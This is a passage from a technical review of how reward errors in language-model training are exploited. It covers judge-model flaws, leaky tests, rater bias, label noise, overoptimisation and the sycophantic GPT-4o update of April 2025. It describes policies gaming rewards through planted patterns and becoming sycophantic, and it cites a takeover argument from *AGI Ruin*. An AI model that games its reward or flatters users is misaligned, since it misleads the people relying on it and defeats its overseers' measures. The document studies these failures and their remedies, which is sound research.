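Each training step used 256 answers. If a pattern appears in 4% of them and the judge model accepts it 60% of the time, the policy receives about six undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of answers earns fewer than one per step, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Ranking patterns by exposure would therefore put the first one higher, despite its lower acceptance rate.

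Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, contained any of the patterns. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares among the patterns between runs. The same flaw in the same judge could then be easy for the policy to find in one run and hard in another.

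In 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judge models, the policy exploited a flaw. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's frequency and its acceptance rate. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of the runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. In five, it ranked highest on neither measure.

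Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy with two patterns at a time, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure gave a different prediction from acceptance rate or from frequency, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs.

A judge model's overall accuracy did little to prevent exploitation. On hard prompts, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three, because the more accurate judge was easier to fool with two of the patterns.

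All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. This is probably largely because training compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each accepted answer if it accepts six. An undeserved reward therefore changes the policy much more when correct answers are rare. Across the experiment, an accepted non-answer had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones. But the hard and easy prompts came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

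Exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first better than which one it ends up exploiting. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook the one the policy had exploited first. When the researchers blocked the pattern that had dominated an earlier run, the policy exploited a different one instead, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

These experiments used one small policy, and the researchers had to teach it the patterns first. The experiments are good evidence that frequency and acceptance rate work together, but much weaker evidence about how often such patterns arise on their own.

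### Errors that the reward repeats

A policy gets many chances to learn from an error only if the error keeps occurring. Egashira and colleagues showed this by making the reward for the programming term unreliable. When the verifier rewarded wrong answers containing the term 80% of the time, the models learned slowly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they stopped exploiting the error, and training was only slightly slower than normal.

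Even a perfectly repeatable error may not lead to exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors in MBPP, a widely used collection of short programming tasks. The tasks have about three tests each on average, so some wrong programs pass. Nobody planted these errors, and they are systematic because the same wrong program passes every time.

Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the tasks. One was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing a separate, larger set of about 100 tests per task. The version trained with the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. Close to half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set contained real mistakes. Most of the others failed because of faults in the larger set or limits on computing resources.

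But on new tasks, the model trained with the original tests did only 0.20 points worse, and the analysis suggested that a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely. The proportion of rewarded programs that were wrong did not rise over 400 training steps, or over 800 steps with two other small models, although a modest increase could easily have gone undetected in one of those two.

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. The untrained models produced most of the same recurring wrong outputs. When a correct program and a wrong one both passed, they earned the same reward, so training did not push the policy from one towards the other.

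Equal rewards can't be the whole explanation, because in roughly one in eight groups with any passing program, every passing program was wrong, so only faulty code was rewarded. Another plausible reason is that the faulty programs had no common trigger. For the most persistent fault, Zhang found 55 wrong programs, all different. A mistake that passes the tests for sorting a list is unlikely to help with a task about dates, whereas a polite opener works on every arithmetic problem.

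The leaky tests therefore satisfy the conditions only within individual tasks. They reliably favour certain wrong programs over others, but knowing which ones earn reward in one task is little help in predicting what will earn reward in another. This result may not hold for larger models or longer training, since a more capable policy might discover a general way to pass weak tests.

### What carries over to human raters

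The reasoning behind the four conditions doesn't depend on who makes the error, because a policy becomes more likely to give answers that score well whether the score comes from a program or from a reward model fitted to human labels. People also make such errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when they check AI systems more capable than themselves.

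An early example comes from OpenAI's 2017 work on human comparisons. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The system learned to hold the hand between the ball and the camera, and people mistook this for a grasp. Their mistake depended on the hand's position and led them to prefer videos with the hand there. The system reached that position often enough to learn from it, and the reward model trained on people's choices kept rewarding it.

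The finding that a verifier's wrongful rejections mostly cause delay does not apply directly to preference labels, because a label compares two answers and any mistake against one favours the other. A verifier grades one answer at a time, so it can reject a correct answer without accepting a wrong one.

Raters' dislikes can be just as exploitable as their likes. Suppose raters dislike answers that admit uncertainty. In their preference labels, a confident wrong answer can then beat a cautious correct one, so the absence of caveats becomes a trigger. If a verifier had the same fault and rejected correct answers with caveats, the policy would drop the caveats but still have to be right.

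The plateau may also look different with a Bradley-Terry score. In the arithmetic experiment, an answer with the polite opener already had the maximum reward of 1, so getting the sum right added nothing. A Bradley-Terry score has no maximum, so the more accurate of two rice answers with headings can still score higher. The policy may therefore keep learning about food safety while it exploits the raters' taste for headings, but it may also keep gaining reward by adding more headings.

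The reward model makes the last condition, that the reward repeats the error, harder to assess. Whether an error can be exploited during training depends on how much the reward model itself overrates a feature. It may not learn a bias that appears in only a few labels. If some raters like headings and others dislike them equally strongly, the two biases may roughly cancel out. The reward model can also introduce errors that no rater made, by mis-scoring answers unlike any in its training data.

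To adapt exposure to this setting, one could combine how often the policy uses a feature with how much the reward model overrates it. Lyu and colleagues tested only judge models that accept or reject answers, so their success rate may not carry over. They and Zhang also trained without RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that penalty should slow exploitation.

The most direct evidence about preference labels in Gupta and Joshi's survey is fairly limited and comes from work on preference-based reinforcement learning. In that work, errors that depended on features of the behaviour seriously weakened a method designed to resist noisy labels, and in some settings a method with no special protection did better. This fits the distinction between random and systematic errors, but it doesn't establish how large the effect would be with human raters and a language model.

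### How predictable are raters' errors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in his essay *AGI Ruin* that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If that is right, an accurate model of their ratings will reproduce the errors, and a system that maximises the predicted ratings will favour answers that people overrate. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently powerful system that learned and maximised the ratings perfectly would kill the raters.

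John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, developed the argument in an online discussion, partly in the voice of a fictional pessimist whose claims he did not fully endorse. He argued that the problem can arise without perfect optimisation, because models can gradually learn to predict rater errors. Training on internet text should make this easier, since the text contains so much information about what people believe and what misleads them. His examples include a popular falsehood that raters reward because they believe it, and detailed citations that impress raters who have no time to check them.

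To support the argument, Wentworth cited an OpenAI experiment that trained strong models on a weaker model's labels. He roughly estimated that in one set of language tasks, the strong model was wrong 34% of the time, with about 28 of those percentage points coming from repeating the weaker model's mistakes. The experiment shows that a capable model can learn its supervisor's errors along with the task. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that the larger strong models repeated fewer of these mistakes, which counts against the idea that greater capability always makes the problem worse.

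The experiment leaves an important part of the argument untested, because the strong models were trained to reproduce labels, not to maximise a reward. A model may predict an error without exploiting it. For example, it may predict that people trust detailed citations but not invent any unless training rewards it for doing so. Still, more capable policies seem likely to try a wider range of persuasive answers, which would make it easier for them to find triggers that a simpler policy would never produce.

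The consistency of a bias also lets developers correct for it, because they can measure it on pairs where the better answer is known. A research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests giving raters help from another AI model and testing whether training should give more weight to labels that raters feel confident about.

Retraining can partly correct a judge model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained judge models on triggers a search had found. Wrongly accepted answers fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that these errors had caused. A new search still found triggers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

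This kind of correction requires someone to recognise the error. A developer can see that headings don't make advice about rice more accurate, but won't correct a false storage time that they also believe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI systems carry out alignment research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If the same happens with preference labels, each round of correction will remove the errors developers can recognise and leave the policy to exploit the rest.

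## Random labelling noise

A policy can't learn to elicit random labelling errors, but they still do harm by weakening the reward for better answers. A reward model fitted to noisy labels may also acquire faults of its own, which a policy can then exploit.

### What random flips do to the signal

Suppose that raters who never slipped would choose B over A in a share p of comparisons, and that each rater has a chance e of recording the opposite of what they meant. B gets a vote when a rater means B and doesn't slip, or means A and does:

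recorded win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If raters prefer B 80% of the time (p) and 20% of labels are flipped at random (e), B wins 68% of the recorded votes. The preferred answer stays ahead as long as e is below one half. At one half every pair is tied, and above one half the order reverses, which in practice would require something like swapped columns in the data file.

In this example, the flips cut B's lead over an even split from 30 points to 18, a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. Because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, detecting a narrow preference with the same confidence takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. The multiplier is higher for lopsided pairs (3.8 for the 80% pair at a flip rate of 20%) because flips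 also make their votes more variable.

Flips shrink the reward too. In the rice example, a 73–27 vote for the long answer produced a score difference of about 1. With 20% flips, the recorded vote is 64–36 and the difference is 0.57. Training at β = 3 then raises the share of long answers to 58% instead of 83%. The developer could restore the 83% share by weakening the penalty until β is about 5.3, so for a single pair the flips have the same effect as weaker optimisation. Across many pairs the effect is uneven, because even a unanimous preference is recorded as an 80–20 vote, and the scores therefore understate large differences in quality more than small ones.

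A verifier can make two kinds of mistake at different rates. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. Being right is then worth 0.7 instead of 1:

signal = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a verifier whose error rates don't depend on the answer's content. If both rates equal e, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2e, the same factor as for preference labels.

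*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of a weaker signal over a whole training run, using a policy that chooses among fixed ways of answering and learns by comparing answers within a group. The average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones in this model equals the signal divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers therefore die out if the signal is positive and take over if it is negative, while the policy drifts if the signal is zero. Noise that leaves the signal positive changes how long learning takes but not the final result.

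That conclusion assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their experiments on Python tasks showed the predicted switch from learning to unlearning when the signal changed sign. But Gupta and Joshi report that at a signal of 0.3, the trained models scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 without noise. So in a run of ordinary length, noise lowered the final score, and by different amounts for two verifiers with the same signal.

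### How much noise training tolerates

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled test of noise in preference pairs. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its labels as correct. They then corrupted a chosen share of those labels and trained a 770-million-parameter model on the resulting data with DPO, for summarising posts and for helpful dialogue.

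Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the starting model more often than not, but at 50% it lost. The label arithmetic would lead one to expect this steep fall near 50%.

Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: flips at a constant rate, flips that are more common when two answers are close in quality, and random errors in the score of each answer. They found that all three did similar harm and concluded that the rate of noise matters more than the type. But all three are random noise, because none ties errors to length, tone or any other feature apart from quality.

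*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a kind of noise that isn't. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on clean labels ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly, and 20% random flips barely changed that, at 62.9%. When flips depended on the length of the answers, a rate of 10% was enough to bring it down to 51.7%. (At 20% it scored 54.3%, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

Gao and colleagues say that 20% to 40% of the pairs used in practice are noisy, but those figures include any label that differs from a reference such as an expert's choice, so they cover bias, ignorance and reasonable disagreement as well as slips. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives a rough upper limit on the rate of independent slips. If every pair had one right choice and slips caused all the disagreement, each contractor would have slipped about 16% of the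 time. The true rate is lower if anything else contributed to the disagreement.

Later studies flipped the rewards from verifiers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MBPP programming tasks while sometimes reversing all the test results for a group of answers. The average score on validation tasks stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached without flips at flip rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. It fell substantially at rates of 40% and above. The confidence intervals are consistent with larger losses, of about three points at a 20% flip rate.

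Reversing a whole group does relatively little damage because it exactly reverses every advantage in the group. The average update is 1 − 2e times the clean one, so it still points the right way. A flipped preference label has the same structure, since it swaps the winner and loser of a comparison. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of the answers individually, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. Flipping whole groups lowered it only to 89.1%. Part of this difference is probably because one wrong reward changes the group average, against which training judges every other answer. However, they repeated most of these runs only once or twice.

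Some models fail at noise levels that others tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the signal is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study they describe, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study left out clipping, a common limit on the size of each update, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

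The reassuring results also depend heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with completely random rewards and 29 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. Some suspect the model had already seen the test, because it could reconstruct 55% of the problems from their first 60%, compared with 4% for a Llama model. If so, good scores under heavy noise may reflect what the model already knew more than what it learned from the signal left in the labels.

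### How a reward model turns slips into something exploitable

A reward model learns from a finite number of labels, and the slips in those labels may not balance out.

Suppose that 25 pairs in the training data each have one answer that ends with an offer of further help and one that doesn't, and that the offer makes no answer better or worse. Raters accidentally mislabel five of these pairs. Each mistake is equally likely to favour the answer with the offer or the one without it, so there is about a 19% chance that at least four of the five favour the answer with the offer. The reward model may then learn to give such offers a small bonus, even though no rater likes them.

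The slips were random, but the reward model now adds the bonus to every new answer that ends with an offer. A policy that sometimes makes such offers can exploit the bonus. Answers have so many features that some will probably pick up a bonus in this way.

Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above the mean is then, on average, only one point above the mean in true quality. The policy therefore improves by only half as much as its reward increases.

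Optimising a policy to score higher on a reward model can also lower its true performance. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced this idea, called **overoptimisation**, in 2022. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites their work as evidence that true performance starts to fall once a policy has moved too far from its starting model.

It is reasonable to infer that random slips contribute to overoptimisation, but the experiments with flipped labels don't establish this. They measured the total loss from flips, without separating the loss due to a weaker signal from the loss due to a reward model's accidental bonuses.

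### Why the largest errors matter most

Kwa and colleagues study whether the usual KL penalty can limit the effect of a reward model's errors. That depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large errors are rare but still likely enough to matter.

Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance that an answer's error exceeds t. The starting model gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a million tries. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.08. If it gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 tries, it also gains at least 10 points, but the divergence is below 0.0002. The policy can therefore get a large reward while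 staying almost identical to the starting model and becoming no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

This strategy no longer helps when the tail is light. If the chance of an error above t falls like exp(−t), gaining the same 10 points requires a KL divergence of about 10 in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

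Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The larger model's scores on text from ordinary language models and the smaller one's scores on random text both looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for strings that one of the reward models overrates. A policy that produced the best such string 1% of the time would raise average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, though, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality.

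Errors that come only from labelling slips should belong to the milder case. A huge error would require a great many independent slips in the same direction, and slips depend on an answer's merit only through how close the two answers are in quality. A reward model's errors on text unlike its training data may be much less mild.

### Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes

Some wrong labels look like noise because they have no feature in common, yet they depend on the policy. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines answer keys for mathematics problems that consisted of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own supposedly wrong answers. An earlier study had used these keys as fully incorrect data and found that the model still learned well. Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of them were correct. After they removed these, training the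 model on the rest left it 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than training on correct keys.

These labels do not meet the definition of random noise. If only correctness counts, all wrong answers to a problem have the same quality, but the verifier accepts only the one in the faulty key, which is a mistake the model tends to make. Gupta and Joshi group such labels with errors that a policy can't exploit. No trigger works across problems, but within a problem the policy earns reward by repeating its own mistake. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on the faulty keys than on correct ones, which is exploitation under the definition given earlier.

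Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 problems. They replaced some of the answer keys either with wrong answers the model had just given or with strings it was unlikely to write, and compared the effects. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on mathematics tests and 27.7% on tests of other subjects.

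| Share of wrong keys | Mathematics: unmatchable keys | Mathematics: own mistakes | Other subjects: unmatchable keys | Other subjects: own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes did more harm than unmatchable keys at every rate. In mathematics the gap was under two points at the middle rates, but when 90% of the keys were the model's own mistakes, it ended up worse than before training. When no answer can match the key, every answer in the group earns the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that problem. It can still learn from the problems with correct keys, which is presumably why the model ended up well ahead of where it started even with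 90% unmatchable keys.

Random labels can do more harm than policy-dependent ones. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as answer keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, a worse result than with the model's own mistakes. A model can guess such a number by luck, unlike the strings in the other experiment, so training may have rewarded guesses unrelated to the problem. Neither study tested that explanation.

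The dependence is strongest when a policy supplies its own labels. A common method rewards whichever answer the policy gives most often, so the more confident the policy is in a mistake, the more of its rewards are wrong. Suppose that out of eight answers, three agree on a wrong result, two are correct and the other three each give a different wrong result. The method wrongly rewards three answers and wrongly rejects two, so five of the eight rewards are wrong. If five answers had agreed on the wrong result and two were still correct, seven rewards would be wrong.

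Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, constructed the rewards for a small model on arithmetic problems so that they could separate the effect of tying rewards to the policy's own answers from the effect of the amount of error. A closer tie strengthened learning when the majority answer was right and strengthened the mistake when it was wrong. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers also did more damage than rejecting correct ones.

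A related problem arises when developers grade each step of a solution by having the policy complete the solution from that step many times. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step gets credit if the policy later corrects itself, and a sound step loses credit if the policy makes a mistake later.

All this evidence concerns answer keys and automatic rewards. There is no reason to expect a human rater's misclicks to match the mistakes a policy makes most often. A policy that grades its own answers, as DeepSeek's does on tasks that are hard to verify, could be much more exposed to grading errors that match its own mistakes.

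### Remedies that fit random noise

The simplest remedy is to collect more labels. This makes up for the weaker signal and reduces the accidental bonuses in a reward model, because random errors are more likely to cancel out across many pairs. Repeated labels on the same pair help for a similar reason, provided that raters make errors independently. New pairs also cover more kinds of answer.

Developers mix in attention checks, which are pairs with an obvious right choice, to find raters who aren't reading. Suppose nine raters in ten mistakenly flip 10% of their labels and the tenth clicks at random. The overall flip rate is 14%. Dropping the tenth rater loses a tenth of the labels but lowers the rate to 10%, and for close pairs the remaining labels carry about 11% more information than the full set.

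A developer who knows the flip rate can also correct the training loss. *Robust DPO*, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, uses:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the recorded choice − e × loss on the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

When 20% of labels are flipped at random (e = 0.2), the corrected loss for a correctly recorded label is 1.33 times the loss on the true label minus 0.33 times the loss on the opposite label. For a flipped label, the two weights are swapped. Averaged over 80% correct and 20% flipped labels, the opposite-label terms cancel, leaving exactly the loss that clean labels would give. The correction does not recover the information lost to flipping, and dividing by 1 − 2e magnifies chance variation more and more as e approaches one half.

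Cai and colleagues derive a similar correction for verifiers, which subtracts the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers from the reward, then divides the result by the signal. They also give a version that needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers, which a developer can estimate by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, these corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward.

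Such methods work best when the errors are random. *CompassDPO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that corrected losses slowed the decline in performance under random flips, but performance still fell noticeably at higher flip rates. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to apparently unreliable labels. Compared with ordinary DPO, it reduced the relative error in the fitted parameters by 0.25 when flips were random and by 0.14 when they depended on features. It used clean validation data for tuning. Zhu and Kang found no consistent gain from Cai and colleagues' second correction on answer keys made from the model's own mistakes, even when they supplied the true error rates.

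*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates the chance that each label was flipped, using features such as the length of the answers. This could catch errors that a single rate misses, but the developer has to decide that a preference for length is a mistake rather than a taste.

Yang and colleagues correct faulty answer keys without needing to know the error rate. They replace a key with the policy's most common answer once that answer has grown steadily more frequent and has remained the most common over time. This raised mathematics scores by an average of 3.9 points when the wrong keys were the model's own mistakes. The method works only while correct answers are becoming more frequent, because a wrong answer that met the same conditions would also replace the key.

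Limiting optimisation pressure is a less certain remedy. When Gao and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, the results generally didn't improve and sometimes got worse. This makes sense if the noise did harm mainly by weakening the reward signal, since a stronger penalty further reduces that signal's effect on the policy. Discarding pairs with uncertain labels worked better for some kinds of noise. A stronger penalty should help when the policy has begun to exploit features that the reward model rewards by accident. A developer can't tell which of the two problems is occurring from the flip rate alone, but can find out by collecting fresh human comparisons during training and checking whether answers are still improving as the reward rises.

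## Systematic bias

Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a systematic bias doesn't because it pushes the labels in the same direction every time. Training can turn even a mild bias into a dominant behavior in the model.

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one contains padding, meaning extra text that adds nothing, and raters choose the padded answer 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this vote into a reward gap of ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If half of the starting model's answers contain padding, the reweighting formula gives:

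padded share = 1.5^β / (1 + 1.5^β)

This comes to 60% at β = 1, 77% at β = 3, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. As in the rice example, strong pressure takes the policy far beyond the raters' split.

Random flips alone do not cause this shift. If raters are unbiased and the answers are equally good, the expected vote is 50–50 at any flip rate, so the reward gap is zero and the padded share stays at half for every β. When raters are biased, collecting more labels makes the developer's reward estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

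### When training makes a behaviour more common

Shapira and colleagues work out when training increases any given behaviour. They apply the result to sycophancy, which they measure as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Under the reweighting formula, the change is exactly:

change in the behaviour's share = covariance(behaviour, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance runs over the starting model's own answers. It is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have a higher exp(β × reward) than the rest, and the behaviour becomes more common in exactly those cases. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't show, the formula becomes:

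change in share = p × (1 − p) × (M1 − M0) / Z

Here p is the starting share, M1 is the average of exp(β × reward) over answers with the behaviour, and M0 is the average over answers without it. For padding at β = 5, M1 is 7.6, M0 is 1 and Z is 4.3. The share rises by 0.25 × 6.6 / 4.3, or 38 points, from 50% to 88%.

The factor p × (1 − p) is very small when the starting model almost never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user thinks, largely avoids amplification. This holds under moderate pressure, but the protection weakens as β rises. If 1% of answers are padded at the start, the share grows to only 7% at β = 5 but reaches 37% at β = 10.

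Under weak pressure, a behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it score higher on average. Under strong pressure, a few exceptional scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. If agreeing answers and corrections start out equally common, agreeing answers rise to 70% of the total at β = 1 but fall to 20% at β = 3. The behaviour of a lightly trained model can therefore be a poor predictor of what heavier training will produce.

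### From the raters' tilt to the reward gap

To trace the reward back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They calculate the log odds that a rater chooses the agreeing answer in each pair, then average these over all the pairs. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and labels are unlimited, this average equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on every mixed pair, the difference is 0.41, the same as for padding.

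Agreeing answers can win most of the votes and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers beat any given correction 65% of the time, while the other 20% are plainly wrong and win only 5% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 53% of the votes, but their average log odds of winning are about −0.09, so very weak training would reduce agreement. At β = 1, however, the agreeing share rises from 50% to 60%, because training drops the plainly wrong answers and keeps the plausible ones.

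Real choices seldom fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the raters' tilt still determines the direction of the average reward gap if the tilt is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. If every probability involved lies between 10% and 90%, a 60–40 tilt is large enough when the average error on mixed pairs is no more than about 3.6 percentage points.

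Shapira and colleagues also discuss why raters might favour agreement. They cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's misconception, in which case the rater's ignorance causes the bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves.

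### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such a tilt, using factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken suggestion. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and thinks the answer is yes. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each prompt, telling the model to support the user in half and correct the user in the other half. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

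The rewards favoured correction on most prompts, but the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of them, which is often enough to matter. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The estimate is rough because the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, and a model instructed to support the user may also write more warmly or assertively. In addition, one of their example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not really a false belief.

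They then split the prompts by which side the rewards favoured, and used the same reward model to pick the best of N answers from a different language model. A larger N made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where the rewards favoured agreement, and rarer where they favoured correction. The theory nearly guarantees this, but the test also shows that a tilt measured on staged answers from one model can predict how selection affects ordinary answers from another. A version of the second model that its developers had trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point, though that comparison can't establish that the tilt was responsible.

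### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users rate responses to their own prompts. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

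The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This can happen because training follows the total reward. In a made-up example, the primary signal subtracts 0.5 for agreeing with a false belief and user feedback adds 0.4. With equal weights the total is −0.05, so agreement declines. If the weights shift to 40% and 60%, the total becomes +0.04 and agreement grows.

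OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users in a small trial liked it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, since it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

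The Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for its models, already discouraged sycophancy, so a thumbs-up for a sycophantic answer was an error by that standard even if the user meant it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

### Length, lists and jargon

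Singhal and colleagues showed in their work on length and RLHF that longer answers tend to win in preference data. This correlation doesn't prove that raters like padding, because longer answers often contain more useful material.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate individual features. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more agreeable or vaguer, without changing anything else. The model then rewrote each result in the opposite direction, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. They used 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair, as did four open reward models and three commercial judge models.

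The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but the majority of human raters preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models favoured lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. People chose the version that agreed more with the user about half the time and the reward models somewhat less often, while the judge models chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

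These results are better evidence of bias in reward and judge models than in raters. When length was the main difference, most people preferred the shorter answer. They may have read with unusual care, because they had to justify every choice in writing and could each judge at most three pairs per study. Raters who label all day, or who can't check the content and so judge by style, may behave differently.

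Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data to find the source of the models' biases. When only one answer was a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. If neither preference reflected real merit, and the starting model used each feature in half its answers, training at β = 5 would raise the share of answers with lists to 96% and the share with jargon to 71%.

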